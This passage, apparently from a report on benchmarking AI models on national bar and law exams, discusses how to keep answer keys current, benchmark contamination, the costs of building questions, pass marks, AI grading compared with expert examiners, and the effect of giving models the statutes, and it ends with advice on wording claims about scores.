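For each question, the firm should store the exam date, the date someone last checked the answer, and the articles the answer depends on. Article numbers work better than the statute labels in TW-LegalBench, because a label like "Civil Act" would flag every civil law question whenever the legislature amends one article.

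With those records, a yearly review is fairly short:

1. List the articles that the legislature has amended or repealed since the last check, along with any rules that the courts have changed. Pull out the questions that depend on them.
2. Have a lawyer answer each one under current law without looking at the key.
3. If the answer is the same, keep the question and record the new date.
4. If the answer has changed, either correct the key or add a date to the facts so that the old law clearly applies. Doing both produces a pair of questions that shows whether a model picks the right version.
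5. Retire a question if no option is now correct and the old rule is of no use to the firm.

The firm should score the questions on old law separately, since a lawyer drafting a new contract needs only the current rule. Old versions of statutes can be hard to find. Germany has no official machine-readable archive of them, and Prior and colleagues relied on a privately run website.

Some researchers avoid the problem by deleting every question whose statute has changed. Prior and colleagues point out that GerLayQA, a collection of about 21,000 German legal questions from an online forum, was built this way. Deleting these questions keeps the answers correct, but the test can no longer show whether a model has learned the amendments.

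### Publishing, holding back and renewing

Hong and colleagues published KMMLU-Pro and committed to releasing questions from the latest exams each year. *KAIO* (2025), which introduces a harder Korean mathematics test, reports that a model scored above 80% on KMMLU-Pro within roughly three months of its release. Better models or exposure to the questions could explain that score. Testing on a newer exam is the simplest way to distinguish the two explanations, and it also brings the law in the test up to date.

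Exams vary in difficulty from year to year, so a lower score on the new paper may not mean a weaker model. The firm can run an older open model, whose training ended before either exam, on both papers. If that model's score also drops by 6 points, the new paper was probably harder.

The Thai benchmark has 498 published cases, 500 kept secret for a public ranking and 672 held in reserve. The published files contain a canary string, a distinctive piece of text that lets developers find the files in their training data and remove them, but only if they look for it.

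Keeping a test secret also has drawbacks. Outsiders can't check the hidden answer keys, and a company whose model runs on its own servers still receives the questions during the test. Licensing exams can't be kept secret because the papers are on a government website, so the firm can hold back only questions it has written itself.

### When the exam has only essays

Many law exams, including the University of Lisbon exams that Canaverde and colleagues used, have no multiple-choice questions. They first had GPT-4o write essays and grade them against the model solutions, but the solutions were too detailed and gave no clear penalties for errors. So they had GPT-4o turn the exams into short questions instead. It produced 10,951 questions, and filtering out duplicates and other problems left 4,723.

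One of the researchers, a practising lawyer, reviewed two small samples of questions. In the first, 4 of 33 answers were wrong and 5 more questions needed minor corrections. Because the sample was small, the true share of wrong answers could be anywhere from about 5% to 27%.

In the second, 12 of 64 questions based on a case description mainly tested reading comprehension. For example, if a contract requires delivery by 1 March and the goods arrive on 5 March, anyone can tell that they were late. Such questions raise the scores of models that know no Portuguese law. Canaverde and colleagues tried and failed to remove them with GPT-4o.

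A larger check, in which two Portuguese lawyers independently answered 350 questions, supports the first estimate. They agreed on 62% of the answers, and 11% of these shared answers differed from the key. Two of the participants also reviewed 13 questions they had supposedly got wrong, and 6 of their answers were as defensible as the official ones. Ambiguity therefore seems to be about as common as outright error.

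Legal changes made 2.3% of the Thai citations outdated over two years, whereas rewriting by a model immediately introduced errors into about 12% of the Portuguese answer keys. A firm that uses a model to rewrite exams needs a lawyer to check every question rather than just a sample.

### Writing or adapting questions instead

Lawyers can also write new questions, which the firm can keep private and tailor to its own work, but writing them is expensive. Humanity's Last Exam, a test of about 2,500 very hard questions written by specialists in many fields, offered $500,000 in prizes, or about $200 a question. Ordinary bar questions should cost less.

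Adapting translated questions to local law can take less work than writing new ones, but the saving depends on how much has to change. Adaptation starts with the audit of answer keys. Some questions need only a new key, while others need new facts. For example, the MMLU question about the father who promised to pay his son's debt raises a problem of consideration under American law that doesn't arise in Korea. A Korean lawyer could rewrite it so that the father agrees by email to stand surety, pays for five months and stops. Article 428-2 of the Civil Act gives no effect to a surety's promise in electronic form, so the creditor can't claim the rest, but the father can't use the defect to recover what he has paid. This rewrite changes the facts, the options and the key, which is most of the work of writing a new question.

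Medical benchmarks are easier to adapt to another country than bar exams. Two-thirds of the grading criteria in the Japanese adaptation of HealthBench could stay as they were, while a bar exam would need more changes.

Adapted questions also keep the American choice of topics, so they would never cover *jeonse*, a common Korean lease in which the tenant pays a large deposit instead of monthly rent. Their one special use is to identify models that give the original American answer, which may be mixing up the two countries' laws or remembering the published answer key.

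The table compares the cost of 150 questions. Apart from the first row, the figures are rough estimates that assume a lawyer costs $100 an hour.

| Method | Work per question | Cost of 150 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Convert official multiple-choice papers | Annotator checks the text | $750–$1,050 |
| Have a model rewrite essay exams | Lawyer checks for 15 minutes | $3,750 |
| Adapt translated questions | Lawyer audits for 20 minutes and spends an hour rewriting 40% of them | $11,000 |
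| Write new questions | Two lawyers spend 90 minutes in all | $22,500 |

Where a country publishes multiple-choice licensing exams with official answer keys, they are the obvious base for a law test. The Seoul firm could convert the latest bar exam for about $1,000 and spend another $3,750 on 25 private questions about the contracts it handles most. Twenty-five questions are too few for a reliable percentage score, but the firm's lawyers can read every answer.

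## Deciding what an exam score says about legal work

After the Seoul firm tests its candidate models on a Korean bar exam, it has to turn each percentage score into a statement that a partner or client can rely on. The pass mark is a natural place to start because new lawyers have to meet it.

### Pass marks

Hong and colleagues applied official pass criteria to the 14 licences in KMMLU-Pro. Most require at least 40% in every subject and 60% on average. The judicial scrivener exam requires only the 40% minimum in each subject. The bar exam has no fixed pass mark because only a certain proportion of candidates pass, so Hong and colleagues used the usual cut-off of about 900 points out of 1,660, or 54.2%.

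A model's average accuracy doesn't show how many exams it would pass. OpenAI's o1 averaged 78.1% and met the criteria for 10 licences, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning on averaged 77.7% and met them for 12. A model can fail an exam because of one weak subject, as three models did because of law on the pharmacist exam. A contract-law firm might still prefer a model that fails only because of criminal procedure, so it needs the subject scores as well as the pass or fail result.

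A pass can also depend on luck. Claude answered 84 of the 150 bar questions correctly, and the pass mark is equivalent to 82. A model that averages 50% on such questions would get 82 or more right about one time in seven.

The bigger problem is that the 900-point pass mark applies to the whole bar exam. Multiple-choice questions are worth 375 of the 1,660 points, and the rest come from essays and drafting legal documents. Claude's 84 correct answers are worth 210 points. To reach 900, it would need 690 of the remaining 1,285 points, or 54%, and KMMLU-Pro has no written questions to test whether it could get them. Candidates who pass may also do much better on the multiple-choice part than on the essays, in which case the overall pass mark, also 54%, is too low a standard for the multiple-choice part alone.

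Hong and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark leaves out written answers and images. It is therefore accurate to say that a model scored above the usual pass mark on the multiple-choice part, but not that it passed the bar exam. Multiple-choice questions make up more of the exam in some other professions. Chen and colleagues note that in Taiwan only judges, prosecutors and lawyers have to write essays, while the other professions in their data use multiple-choice questions, sometimes with interviews.

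The title of *Self-Verification is All You Need To Pass The Japanese Bar Examination* (2026) makes a stronger claim than the study supports. It tests models on exam questions in their original format, under the official scoring rules, but the exam also has a writing test, on which earlier models did badly.

### Written exams outside the United States

*Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada, 2026) used 21 questions from the writing tests of 2021 to 2023. Each question describes the facts at length, and the candidate has to find the legal issues and argue an answer. GPT-4o, o3 and Claude 3 Opus produced 189 answers, and seven members of a Japanese law faculty, one for each subject, marked them.

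The average mark was 25.6 out of 100. In the real exam, a score below 25 is an automatic failure. On the Civil Code, which matters most to a firm that handles contracts, no model averaged more than 18.3 under any set of instructions. Each subject had only one marker, so strict marking could partly explain the low Civil Code marks. All three models date from 2024 or early 2025, so current ones would probably do much better.

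The written answers also contained false legal references, which a multiple-choice test can't detect because the models only pick an option and cite nothing. A law graduate checked every statute and precedent that the models mentioned. About 15% of the 2,575 references to statutes were false, as were 67% of the 441 references to precedents.

Expert marking is slow, so larger tests use AI models as graders. *LEXam* has 2,841 open questions from law exams at the University of Zurich, with model answers by the professors who set them. Three AI models mark each answer against the professor's, and the lowest of the three marks counts, which limits the effect of a lenient grader. GPT-5 scored highest, with 70.2 out of 100. Models did worse on Swiss law than on international or general legal questions. They also did worse in German than in English, so language may explain part of that gap.

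Three lawyers with Swiss law degrees marked 50 of the answers to check the AI graders. The researchers compared each lawyer's mark and the AI mark with the average of the other two lawyers' marks. The AI mark was closer on 36, 34 and 37 of the 50 answers in the three comparisons. This supports using the AI graders to compare models. It doesn't show how 70.2 compares with students' scores, because university restrictions kept those scores out of the study.

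Closeness to the average expert can also hide real disagreement among experts. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) gave a mock Thai bar exam to eight models and 42 law students and bar candidates. Three examiners wrote the questions for the study, so no model could have seen them in training. Staff copied the models' answers into ordinary exam booklets, and the examiners marked all 50 participants' answers without knowing that any came from models.

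The models averaged 13.1 out of 30 and the human candidates 12.0. The pass mark was 15. Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 20 and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 16, so three of the eight models passed, as did 15 of the 42 people. (The paper's text counts two models, but its table of scores shows three.)

The three examiners then marked 15 of the same answers independently, as did 26 AI models. They disagreed most over three answers that reached the right result on a company director's authority without citing the decisive section of the code, a case the official marking rules don't cover.

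| Answer | Examiner A | Examiner B | Examiner C | Claude 4.6 Opus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 8 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5.5 | 7 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |

Each question is marked out of 10, and a six-point difference on one question would reduce a total of 20 to 14, which is below the pass mark. None of the 26 AI graders consistently marked as strictly as examiner A, and 22 of them gave marks close to those of B and C. A firm that used AI graders here would see close agreement and might never learn that a qualified examiner would have failed the answer.

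*GradeLegal* (2026), a study of automatic grading for German legal cases, notes that existing legal benchmarks don't directly test whether a model's marks agree with an expert's. The Seoul firm can have two of its lawyers mark a sample of answers. They should agree beforehand on how much to deduct for a missing citation, because the deduction can determine whether a model passes.

### When the model has the statute

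A legal assistant can look up the law, so a low score without legal text may understate what it can do. Mahadi and colleagues tested this in August 2026 on 199 questions from the 2022 and 2023 Bangladesh bar exams, in the original Bangla and in a machine translation into English. Six small open models answered with no legal text, with irrelevant legal text, or with five sections found by either a keyword search or a search by meaning.

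The table shows the two strongest models. An answer counted only if it was right in all four orders of the options, as in Mahadi and colleagues' 150-question test.

| Text in the prompt | Qwen3.5-4B, Bangla | Qwen3.5-4B, English | Gemma-4-E2B, Bangla | Gemma-4-E2B, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5% | 28.1% | 8.5% | 21.1% |
| Irrelevant legal text | 11.1% | 25.1% | 11.1% | 19.6% |
| Keyword search | 24.1% | 44.2% | 27.1% | 37.7% |
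| Search by meaning | 28.6% | 50.8% | 37.7% | 49.7% |

Scores rose a great deal with the relevant law and hardly at all with irrelevant text. The strict scoring makes every figure look low. With the answer options in one fixed order, Qwen3.5-4B using semantic search scored 55.8% in Bangla and 67.8% in English.

The gain is still much smaller than in the 150-question test, where the prompt always contained the section with the answer. In that test, giving the same Qwen model the law recovered 74% of the marks it had been missing. On the real exam, search by meaning recovered 21% of the missing marks in Bangla and 32% in English.

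The search may have missed the right section, or the models may have failed to use it. The bar exam's answer keys don't identify the section each question depends on, so Mahadi and colleagues couldn't tell these causes apart. The questions in the other test may also have been easier, because an AI model wrote each one around a single section.

Choi and colleagues gave models the relevant articles, selected by a legally trained researcher, so the models didn't have to find them. Compared with sample answers alone, adding the articles raised Claude 3 Opus's score from 30.4 to 37.1 out of 100, but raised o3's and GPT-4o's by only about one point each. The gains may have been limited because the articles helped models identify the right law more than apply it. Among answers with markers' comments, the share criticised for missing or wrong statutes fell from 34% to 17%, while the share criticised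 for weak application of the law to the facts fell only from 31% to 28%. The statutes also reduced false citations, from 17.6% to 5.1% of Claude's references and from 30.8% to 22.8% of o3's.

Supplying the law can therefore do much to make up for a model not knowing a rule when the question depends on one section and the search finds it. It helps much less with a long problem in which the model has to work out which facts matter.

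The firm can measure both effects by running its exam three times, first with no legal text, then with whatever its own search tool finds, and finally with the articles a lawyer has identified for each question. If the model scores 55%, 65% and 80%, better search could add up to 15 points. Fixing the remaining 20 points of errors would take a better model or a lawyer's review. The score from the second run measures the model together with that search tool and that collection of statutes, and it may change if the firm replaces any of them.

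### What developers report

Leading developers still mostly describe multilingual ability in general terms. The capabilities summary in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) lists multilingual tests alongside healthcare and the life sciences but gives no score for any country's law. The Global-MMLU figures on Anthropic's documentation page for Claude combine all subjects.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) opens with seven points on topics such as cybersecurity, monitoring and resistance to misuse, but none on languages or law. Because it is a safety document, a system card may be the wrong place to look for evidence of legal knowledge. Scores on translated benchmarks still circulate on third-party sites such as LLM Stats, which lists MMMLU scores for 45 models, including some from Anthropic and Google.

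Local tests are more useful only if the developer reports a separate score for law. OpenAI's IndQA, a set of questions about Indian culture written by experts in India, groups law with ethics. Upstage's separate score on the Korean legal benchmark KBL comes closer to what the Seoul firm needs. The firm should ask other developers for a law score on a named exam, along with the number of questions. If they have none, the firm's own test is better evidence than anything in their published material.

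### Wording the claim

Mahadi and colleagues warn, "Bar-exam performance is not evidence of competence to advise a person." They note, among other reasons, that the exam involves no client facts, drafting or citation checking.

The exam question about the promised gift states that the aunt put her promise in writing. A real client may not think to mention the letter, and a model that doesn't ask could conclude that the aunt can withdraw under article 555. To make a claim about the model's advice, the firm would need lawyers to review its work on realistic files, including some with missing facts.

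The wording of the questions and the number of options also affect what a score means. *LEXam* includes 385 multiple-choice questions, each with five legal statements, and the model must pick the option that sorts them correctly. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 68.6% with four options and 35.6% with 32. Lucky guesses explain only part of the drop, since correcting for them still leaves about 58% and 34%. The 32 options cover every possible combination of the five statements, so the model has to judge all five correctly. If its errors are independent, a score of 35.6% corresponds to judging each statement correctly about 81% of the time.

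A statement about a score should therefore give the format along with the country, exam, date, language and pass mark, and say whether the model had access to the statutes. Suppose the firm tests a model on Korea's latest bar exam and it gets 96 of the 150 multiple-choice questions right (an invented result). This version claims too much:

> Model X has passed the Korean bar exam and can advise clients on Korean law.

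The test supports this one:

In February 2026 we gave Model X the 150 multiple-choice questions from South Korea's 15th bar exam (January 2026). The questions were in Korean and had five options each. The model had no access to statutes or the internet. It answered 96 correctly (64%, with a margin of error of about 8 percentage points). The usual pass mark is about 54% of the points for the whole exam, and most of those points come from the essay and drafting papers, which we did not test. We also did not test the model's ability to advise clients.
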